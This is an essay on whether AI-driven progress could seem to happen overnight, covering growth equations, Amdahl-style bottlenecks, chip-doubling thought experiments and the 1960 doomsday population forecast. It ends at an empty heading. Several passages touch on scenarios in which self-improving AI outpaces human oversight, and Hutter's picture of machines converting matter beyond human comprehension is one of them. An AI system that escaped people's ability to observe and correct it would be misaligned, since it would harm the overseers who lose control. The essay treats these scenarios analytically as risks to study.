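# Would Progress Look Overnight Once Human Intelligence Is No Longer the Bottleneck?

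## The claim, and the growth curves behind it

People have so far done most of the research and engineering behind new technology, at the speed of human thought. Forecasts about artificial intelligence often claim that if machines took over that work, human thinking would no longer limit the pace of progress, and changes that would have taken decades could arrive so quickly that they seemed to happen overnight. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known early form in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion". The term now means a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

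Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Human thinking limits the pace of technological progress.
2. Machines can remove that limit, by thinking faster than people, better than people, or in far greater numbers.
3. Nothing else then holds the pace near human speed.
4. So people would see the change as sudden.

The main objection is that other things might still limit the pace. Experiments, factories, chip supply and institutions all take time, and a faster researcher would still have to wait for them. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the premise, because removing a limit can make progress faster without making it sudden. Doubling the present pace, for example, would be remarkable but would not look overnight.

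### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one that cost twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

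Good didn't say how long the explosion would take. He wrote that human intelligence would be "left far behind", which could mean within a week or within a century. He thought the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but that forecast failed. Alan Turing had been only slightly more definite in 1951, when he said that once machines could think, it would not take them long to outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

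In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would mean throwing away all the previous rules, from the human point of view, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

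Vinge bases this on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait by whether animals with it survive and breed. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can run the trial in their heads. Someone who imagines a rope snapping can pick a thicker one without falling into the river. Vinge reckoned that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

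The analogy supports the idea that faster minds invent faster, but it gives weaker support to the premise that nothing else would limit the pace. A mind can simulate only what it already understands well enough. Even with their advantage over natural selection, people still build prototypes and run drug trials because what they imagine is often wrong.

Vinge also asked readers to picture a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Wall-clock time is what a human's clock measures, while subjective time counts the faster mind's thinking steps. At that speed, the prisoner gets through a year of thought in about half a minute of wall-clock time, and some 19,000 subjective years in a wall-clock week. But a bacterial culture that needs eight hours to grow still needs eight hours, which is a wait of about nine hundred subjective years for the prisoner. Whether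 progress looks overnight to people depends on wall-clock time, which includes such waits.

Later writers proposed timescales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, AI systems at the level of human experts automate AI research in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

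### Four kinds of growth

How sudden this would look depends partly on the shape of the growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) sets out the main shapes as equations. In these equations, A is some measure of capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it changes.

In exponential growth, a quantity A grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so dA/dt = kA. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/k.

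Super-exponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. One rule that produces it is dA/dt = kA ln A. For a starting value A₀ above 1, the solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt)), so the exponent grows exponentially. A becomes extremely large but is still finite on any given date.

Singular growth is super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date, t*. The best-known kind is hyperbolic growth, which in its simplest form follows dA/dt = kA². The solution is A(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), whose denominator goes to zero as t approaches t*.

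Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, then levels off at a ceiling K, forming an S-curve. It follows the equation dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. The subtracted term is negligible while A is small, but it grows until it cancels the first term as A approaches K.

In the table below, all four quantities start at 2 and reach 4 after two years. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular (t* = 4) | Logistic (K = 100) |
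|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite | 7.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 256 | – | 15 |
| 8 | 32 | 65,536 | – | 26 |
| 10 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – | 42 |
| 20 | 2,048 | about 10³⁰⁸ | – | 96 |

At year three, the highest of the four curves is less than one and a half times the lowest, but a year later one of them has gone to infinity. An observer with noisy measurements at year three would struggle to pick the right curve. Ord warns of the same difficulty for AI, because without strong assumptions about the equation, returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. The exponential and logistic curves stay close for even longer, so critics can always ask whether a boom is the lower half of an S-curve.

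Few people take the infinity literally. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does, and he reads a singularity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality some time before t*. He also shows that a singularity is hard to get, because AI systems improve in steps, each one helping to build the next. Such a process can reach infinity by a finite date only if the steps shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The usual illustration is a series of ever shorter doublings in computer speed. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the duration of real steps can shrink towards zero.

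### Why exponential growth is not enough

An exponential curve has no "knee," the point where people often say slow growth turns explosive. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in any decade, from 1 to 32 in the first and from 32 to 1,024 in the second. The apparent bend on a chart depends on where the chart ends. With a two-year doubling time, the curve passes a tenth of its final height about six and a half years before the end of the chart, so extending the chart by a decade moves the bend a decade later.

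Exponential growth alone does not imply that change would look sudden. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives two examples. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, but takes about 70 years to double. Computing power grew by 60% a year and improved roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades. This improvement was important, but it affected society and the economy gradually.

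The argument holds only if the doubling time is short by human standards or shrinks over time. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. This is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate, but most legislatures couldn't draft a bill quickly enough to keep up with it.

The same Princeton post raises a further doubt about what the curve measures. Computer chess programs improved almost linearly for more than thirty years on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, while the computing power and algorithms behind them improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers might make only linear progress, and Good would be wrong to say "unquestionably". Ord answers part of this well by pointing out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same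 record is exponential when measured in odds, and neither description is the only correct one. His answer leaves open whether a steep curve in some technical measure leads to anything that people outside the field would notice.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's arithmetic

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the speed of a whole process, so speeding up the others helps little. The standard way to calculate its effect comes from computer designer Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

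If a project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent building things and waiting for results, thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 years, a speed-up of about five. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09 years. Instantaneous thinking saves only about another month, cutting the total to one year, so faster thinking alone can speed up the project by at most a factor of ten. That limit would be a factor of two if thinking had taken half the time, and a factor of a hundred if it had taken 99%.

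*AI 2027* includes a bottleneck of this kind. In March 2027, according to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*, the scenario's fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer at 30 times human speed, but overall progress is only four times faster because computing power is short. Amdahl's law gives the same fourfold speedup when thinking goes from three quarters of the total time to none. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, expects modest gains like this to compound into a takeoff of about a year. The AI researchers surveyed for the scenario mostly expected that many AI helpers would make their work somewhat faster, even with a fixed amount of computing power.

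Amdahl's formula assumes that the rest of the project takes as long as before, but better thinking might shorten it, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. Vinge drew a related distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. The formula's limit constrains the fast mind more than the better one. Economists would ask whether thought and experiment are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, or complements, meaning that it can't. The answer probably differs from field to field.

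Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress at the human pace into every year, even if the growth curve kept its shape. A technology that used to double every two years would double about every ten weeks. Amdahl's law rules out an unlimited speed-up as long as some slow step remains, but the speed-up that remains possible can still be more than institutions can handle.

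### Three meanings of "overnight"

In the strictest, mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when some quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. Some equations have this property, but hardly anyone expects it of the world. Vinge, who popularized the word, used it somewhat differently, to mean "a point where our models must be discarded". He described the change as an exponential runaway, but exponential growth doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

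In the sense that matters most for policy, a transformation can also be overnight if it is too fast for people to observe, understand and respond to its stages while it happens. Growth doesn't have to become infinite or jump suddenly for this to occur. It depends on the people as much as on the technology, since a security team can react in hours and a parliament may need years. Ord worries that faster AI research could outrun safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to react, and that larger jumps between one model and the next would take away the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, addresses the same mismatch in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants developers to slow the growth in capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

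Finally, a change may surprise people who could have kept up with it had they been watching. Vinge expected the singularity to come as "a great surprise", perhaps even to the researchers involved. But a change can be surprising without being fast. Suppose a machine performs at 1% of an expert's level and doubles its performance every year. After six years it is at 64% and still can't replace the expert. A year later it can. People who checked only whether it could replace the expert would see a sudden change, even though the doubling rate stayed the same and anyone charting the machine's scores would have had years of notice.

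Each of the eight cases below raises three separate questions: whether anything actually grows toward infinity, whether people can respond during the change, and whether they see it coming.

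## Computers that design faster computers: a thought experiment

The simplest version of the argument involves only computer chips and the researchers who make them faster. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls it the "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. He quotes a short version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted online in 1996.

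Chip speed doubles about every two years. Suppose it takes two years because that is how long the researchers need to think. Now let AI systems as capable as those researchers take over, running on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes two years, because they start at human speed. After that they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one year of wall-clock time. The doubling after that takes six months, the next one three months, and the total is

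2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten doublings, the chips are about a thousand times faster and a day and a half remains. After twenty, they are about a million times faster and two minutes remain. Infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, so this is singular growth, and it doesn't require the researchers to become any cleverer. In this thought experiment, human thinking speed is the only bottleneck, and no other replaces it once the machines remove it.

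### Solomonoff's original

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, whose version relied on more researchers instead of faster ones. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, so a fixed budget would buy more artificial researchers each year, and they would help to bring the cost down faster still. He wrote this as two equations:

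dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community at the start counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, the percentage improvement in computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years.

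With these equations, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget, and the size of the budget only changes the date. If the yearly budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. A tenth of that budget delays it to about 11 years, and a hundredth to about 21 and a half.

In the 11-year case, the community takes a little over five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size shortly before the end of the tenth year, and a hundred times about a year later. People who waited for a tenfold increase before paying attention would have about a year's notice, rather than the decade they would have had if they had trusted the equations.

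Like Ord, Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations were breaking down. He also identified the continued fall in the cost of computing as the weak point. That fall had depended on new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought a hundredfold larger research community likely within the 11 years, and his "future shock" needs only that hundredfold increase, not an infinite one. He compared the result to a single year that brought relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, any one of which might take a person years to understand.

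### How little speed-up is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity requires much less than halving the time at every step. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, then decided that this was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that a singularity still occurs if speed grows only as the square of knowledge, but that growth is exponential if speed is merely proportional to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that when a quantity x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power, any power above 1 produces a singularity. A power of 2 produces it at time 1, and a power of 1.01 at time 100.

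Ord restates the result using generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to produce its successor, and the nth generation runs n times faster than the first. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The total time grows without limit, but very slowly. A thousand generations take 15 years and a million take 29. If the nth generation instead runs n² times faster than the first, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. In this second case, the hundredth generation is only about 2% faster than the one before it, so shrinking percentage gains in speed don't rule out a singularity.

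All these versions assume that each generation takes the same amount of research. If each doubling of chip speed required twice as much research as the last, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed, and every doubling would take two years, giving the familiar exponential growth. If each doubling required 50% more research, the intervals would be 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and speed would become infinite after eight years instead of four. Ord lists rising research needs among the obstacles, since Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, has in practice required more and more researchers.

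### Engineers who use chips and engineers who run on them

For decades, chip designers have used computers built from each generation of chips to help design the next, without runaway progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains why that record doesn't refute the thought experiment. He asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, or if someone gave them computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that the engineers couldn't learn from the design. He guesses that the doubling time would change very little, perhaps from 18 months to 19 in the first case and to 17 in the second, because the engineers' computers were not what limited their progress.

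Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't work at Intel. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and he answered that a cluster of old machines would probably manage it, though simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. The exact numbers matter less than the comparison between human engineers and engineers who are software running on the chips. If the software-based engineers got chips from six doublings ahead, with no new knowledge, their research would go 64 times faster by the outside clock. Yudkowsky likens the human engineers to someone who buys a single bond and spends the interest, and the software-based ones to someone who reinvests it all.

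His equation for the second group is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the subjective time elapsed for the researchers. Computer speed grows exponentially with subjective time, and subjective time passes at the speed of the computers, so y goes to infinity at a finite date. A stall in chip progress that would last ten years among human engineers lasts ten subjective years among the software ones, which is about 57 calendar days if they run 64 times faster than people.

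That works only if the engineers can get past the stall by thinking. Yudkowsky supposes that robotics improves along with the chips, so the researchers' hands and sensors speed up as well as their minds. If robotics lagged, he would replace the chip improvement curve in the equation with the one for sensors and manipulators. His own version therefore already includes the next bottleneck after human thinking, which is handling physical things. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and offers it to show how a strong feedback loop affects a growth curve. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the model leaves out inputs that even the simplest standard growth models include, and that growth factors can reinforce one another without growth speeding up.

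### The time it takes to go round the loop

Moravec and Yudkowsky used continuous equations, in which any improvement, however small, feeds back immediately. With these equations, the chips in the opening example reach infinite speed after 2.9 years instead of four, because the researchers speed up a little every moment instead of waiting for the next doubling. The steps delay infinity by only about a year here, but Ord shows that in other cases they can prevent growth from ever reaching it.

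Ord starts from the equation that economists usually choose, dA/dt = kA^p, where A is capability. (He writes the exponent as r, but this report uses r for returns to research effort.) Growth is linear when p is 0, faster than linear but slower than exponential when p is between 0 and 1, exponential when p is 1, and hyperbolic when p is above 1. With this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time.

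Whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the equation. If dA/dt is any positive function f(A), the time needed to go from a starting level A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards. With f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so A reaches infinity at a finite date. With f(A) = A ln A, the super-exponential rule already described, the integral grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so A never reaches infinity. This kind of growth is usually called double exponential. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured it because he couldn't see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he derives it by letting the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially while knowledge feeds back into computing speed. Among continuous equations, only a narrow range between exponential and singular growth produces double exponentials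 and their even steeper relatives, and Ord would give them little attention if the equations were all that mattered.

But real feedback happens in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI, each step leads from one system to its successor. Ord calls the length of this step the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

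Suppose A starts at 2 and increases by A² at each turn. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If each turn takes one unit, the stepwise version goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is double-exponential, but every value is finite, and so is the number of turns before any given date. As long as the generation time stays fixed, no rule for the size of the gains can produce a singularity, even if the doubling time shrinks towards zero.

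Ord calls the need to fit infinitely many turns into a finite time the Zeno condition, after the philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many shorter parts. He proves that a singularity also requires the gains from all the turns to add up to infinity. Meeting one condition easily doesn't make up for failing the other.

He illustrates this with two extreme processes, which show that a "singularity" has little to do with suddenness. Both start at A = 1. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times sum to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds just 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum but the gains do not, so A goes to infinity after about 100 units. Yet after a little more than two units, A has 620 digits in the first process and is only about 3 in the second.

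The chip story passes both of Ord's tests because each generation takes half as long as the one before, but it passes only if the halving never stops. The thirty-first doubling would take six hundredths of a second, including the time to make the chips. Among the loops that matter for AI, Ord estimates that rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly while the slow parts stay the same.

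### The same story with a one-month minimum

Suppose no new chip can go from idea to working machine in less than a month, however fast its designers think. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, as before. The sixth, which would have taken about three weeks, now takes a month, as does every later doubling.

In month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original story, these chips are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed now grows exponentially, doubling twelve times a year, or about 4,000-fold annually, so each year brings the progress that human researchers would have made in 24. Someone who checked the speed once a year, starting at month 0, would record 1, 1, 2, 4, 64 and 262,144. The first four figures would cause no alarm, and most governments would still be debating what the fifth meant when the sixth arrived.

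The length of the minimum matters enormously.

| Shortest possible generation | Growth per year once it applies | Years of human-pace progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 2 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 4 |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 8 |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | 24 |
| 1 week | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵-fold | 104 |

If each chip generation takes at least a year, progress runs at twice the speed of Moore's law, and institutions could probably keep up. If the minimum is a month, they almost certainly couldn't. The thought experiment doesn't settle which minimum is right, because that depends on how long it takes to make and test a chip, which researchers can't find out by thinking faster.

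Ord expects an AI explosion to follow roughly this course. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, provided each generation still improves the system by a constant percentage. If each generation adds only a constant amount, growth is linear instead. Finally the improvements run out and capability plateaus. The ceiling might be the limit of what any intelligence could do, or something lower, such as the limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Growth would therefore level off, as the S-curve objection holds, but only after the abrupt part.

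The monthly doubling may be too cautious. By month 60, the researchers have some 22,000 subjective years to think while they wait a month for the factory. In that time they might skip several generations and order a chip far better than the next one. If the gain per turn kept growing this way while each turn still took a month, the result would be something like Ord's double exponential. How many generations they could skip depends on how much a designer can get right without building anything, a question that Vinge's analogy between thought and simulation also left open.

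### What outsiders and insiders would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asks who would perceive such an explosion. He distinguishes outsiders, ordinary humans who don't speed up, from insiders, minds living as software on the accelerating machines.

Outsiders are needed at first to make the hardware. As the insiders send out blueprints for better computers and factories, people become too slow to contribute and can only watch a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter". If a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers, outsiders can record what the machines do and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind until their recording equipment is too slow. After that, they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter suspects that the activity would look like noise, since perfectly compressed information is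 indistinguishable from random data. If the machines instead convert more and more matter into computers, people will notice without having to interpret anything, because they will be competing with the machines for resources.

Hutter's main point about insiders is that they cannot feel a uniform speed-up. If their minds and everything around them accelerate by the same factor, every clock, conversation and experiment in their world keeps the same speed relative to the others. They could detect the change only by looking outside, where the rest of the universe would appear to slow down. Under singular growth, they would experience an endless future within a finite stretch of outside time, and the outside world would appear to slow gradually to a halt.

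The effect is different when the minds speed up but the laboratory doesn't. Hutter points out that such a mind can reflect more before each decision but has less new information to reflect on. The chip designers with the one-month minimum are in this position. People outside see 24 years of progress in a year, but by month 60 the designers wait 22,000 subjective years for each doubling, which would feel to them like stagnation.

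In Solomonoff's version, computing power goes into more minds instead of faster ones. No individual speeds up or becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole may invent more per year. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either inside or outside. He is right about intelligence as such, but the chips, medicines or weapons the process produced could overwhelm people without their ever judging how clever its inventors were. Vinge made a similar distinction in the mailing-list debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that software copies of human brains running at higher speed would be no greater "within themselves", but that the outside world would be dealing with a form of superhumanity.

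In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney predicted "social shear", with ideas leaving the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change had long limited growth. If he is right, a millionfold improvement in chips might leave the world outside the data centres with a backlog of unused inventions. Life there would then change more slowly than the speed of the chips suggests, at least in everything that depends on outsiders' own decisions.

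### What the thought experiment takes for granted

Hutter calls the doubling argument the most compelling one for a singularity. Yudkowsky (1998), its best-known advocate, wrote on the same mailing list that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He saw no reason to assume that the doublings would continue forever or that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He also considered the argument pessimistic because it leaves out any increase in intelligence. He expected the singularity to take between an hour and a year once an AI with superhuman scientific ability existed. According to Chalmers, the 1996 essay put the singularity no later than 2021, and Yudkowsky later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

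Hanson (1996) identified the main gap in an early version of the thought experiment. He replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that somebody would have to show that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. The historical record shows a doubling every two calendar years. While all researchers are human, calendar time and subjective time pass together, so the same data fit both readings. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2008 but preferred the subjective reading because research causes progress and the motion of the planets doesn't. But factories, test runs and investment also cause progress and take calendar time, and we can't separate their contribution from that of thought using the historical record.

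Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into three groups, all of which could apply to the chip story. Structural obstacles are reasons the feedback might not amplify itself: human intelligence might be close to the upper limit, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish. He takes diminishing returns most seriously. If one generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain over infinitely many generations is only about 21%. Ord's second condition then fails, however fast the generations follow one another. Chalmers points out that a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

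Correlation obstacles arise when one capability grows explosively but little else improves with it. Chip speed might soar while the ability to cure diseases or settle conflicts barely improved. Some measures can even become infinite without much else changing. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. Whether that matters depends on how hard the tasks were.

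The last group, manifestation obstacles, covers cases where the capacity exists but nobody uses it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention. Chalmers considers these obstacles the most serious, and thinks a lack of motivation or active prevention is the most likely of them. Hutter agrees that a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle, but doesn't think it very likely. Both think present computers are far enough from the physical limits to leave room for an enormous change.

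Chalmers's list of obstacles has no separate entry for the time that building and testing take, though in the one-month example this time alone removes the singularity. The closest entry is a shortage of resources, but more energy or money doesn't necessarily speed up a slow process. Ord suggests that governments might track this time by requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A shrinking generation time would give outsiders some warning while the growth curve still looked ordinary.

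## The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in November 2026

The self-improving chips are imaginary, but world population followed a similar curve for nearly two thousand years. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

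The forecast seems to have been partly a joke, since it set doomsday on a Friday the 13th and came with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady. But the curve did fit the population estimates, which typically differed from it by only about 7%.

### The formula and the real figures

The formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The .87 puts the date at 13 November, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left, and it doubles whenever about half the remaining time has passed. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own constants give 0.503. The slip doesn't affect the date.)

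The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. When they ran it backwards, it gave about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is the right order of magnitude, but it put the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The table compares the formula with the United Nations estimates listed in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

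| 1 January | Formula (billions) | UN figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 2.99 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.03 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.13 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.98 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.27 |

For the day before population becomes infinite, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. The engineers expected technology to keep everyone fed, so they wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". On 13 November 2026 the actual population was about 8.33 billion, growing by 0.83% a year.

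The growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, only three years after the paper appeared, but anyone comparing the total population with the forecast would have seen no shortfall for another thirty years. The population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, and although growth dropped below the formula's rate around 1975, the earlier gains kept the population above the curve until about the end of 1993. In 1994, halfway to the forecast date, Willms still found the population ahead of schedule in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*.

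### More people, more ideas, more people

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. The number of fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, follows a logistic curve because the flies compete for limited food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike flies, can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, so the researchers let the growth rate rise with the population.

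They did not explain in any detail how numbers turn into faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer did, using data that went back a million years. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. With A for the level of technology, p for population and g for inventiveness per person, technology improves at the rate

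(dA/dt)/A = gp.

The other half of the loop comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until it has used up whatever the available technology can provide. Kremer writes output as Ap^α, with the amount of land fixed and α below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1). If that income always returns to subsistence, better technology ends up supporting more people instead of richer ones, and population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α at about two thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Putting the halves together gives

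(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α),

so the growth rate is proportional to the population, which is hyperbolic growth.

Over the long run, the population growth rate has risen roughly in proportion to population. In Kremer's table, population rises about 750-fold between 10,000 BC and 1960, from 4 million to 3 billion, and the growth rate rises about 450-fold. Kremer also found that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than the long-run trend alone, since many things increase over time without causing one another. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the Malthusian half by comparing countries before industrialisation, and found that better technology eventually led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

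This loop matters more to the argument about AI than the doomsday date does. If Kremer is right, the supply of human thought limited the pace of progress for most of history, and the supply of food limited how many people there were to think.

### The link that broke

Technology eventually removed the food limit for much of the world, but people did not respond by having ever more children, so growth in output stopped driving growth in population. Demographers call this change the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as "the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families".

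Kremer's fuller model shows how the acceleration could have brought about its own end. Population can't adjust instantly, because children take time to be born and grow up. As technology improved faster, output began to grow faster than population, so incomes rose above subsistence. Once incomes were high enough, further increases came with slower population growth. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas.

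Income probably isn't the whole explanation. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, report that most of the worldwide fall in fertility has come from poor and middle-income countries, and from women with less money and schooling. They conclude that, as of 2026, humanity has probably dropped below replacement fertility, the number of births needed to keep the population steady in the long run. The year in which the 1960 forecast had population becoming infinite may therefore be the first in which people had too few children to replace themselves.

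No physical limit forced population growth to slow. The world has added more than five billion people since 1960, and the UN expects it to add about two billion more before the population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*, experts think the Earth could feed that many people under optimal conditions, but not under present ones. The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2. The engineers had wanted a worldwide control, their "peoplo-stat", to bring families down to just above two children, by taxes or legislation if necessary, and they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. Most of the fall happened without any such control.

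The UN's population figures and projections now flatten like an S-curve. The S-curve objection is right about the shape here, but its usual explanation, that growth runs into a ceiling, doesn't apply. Someone who fitted a logistic curve in 1960 to an estimate of the world's maximum food supply would have been forecasting the wrong thing.

The hyperbola could not have lasted in any case. The formula gives a population of about 240 billion nine months before the final date, and the population would then have to double infinitely many times within the length of a single pregnancy. Ord's generation time has a firm minimum in humans. But births slowed some sixty years before that minimum could have limited growth, and even at the 1963 peak growth rate, the population would have taken about 31 years to double. The growth was slow enough that demographers could count it as it happened and couples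 could change their plans within a generation, so it was not overnight.

### Can AI workers mend the link?

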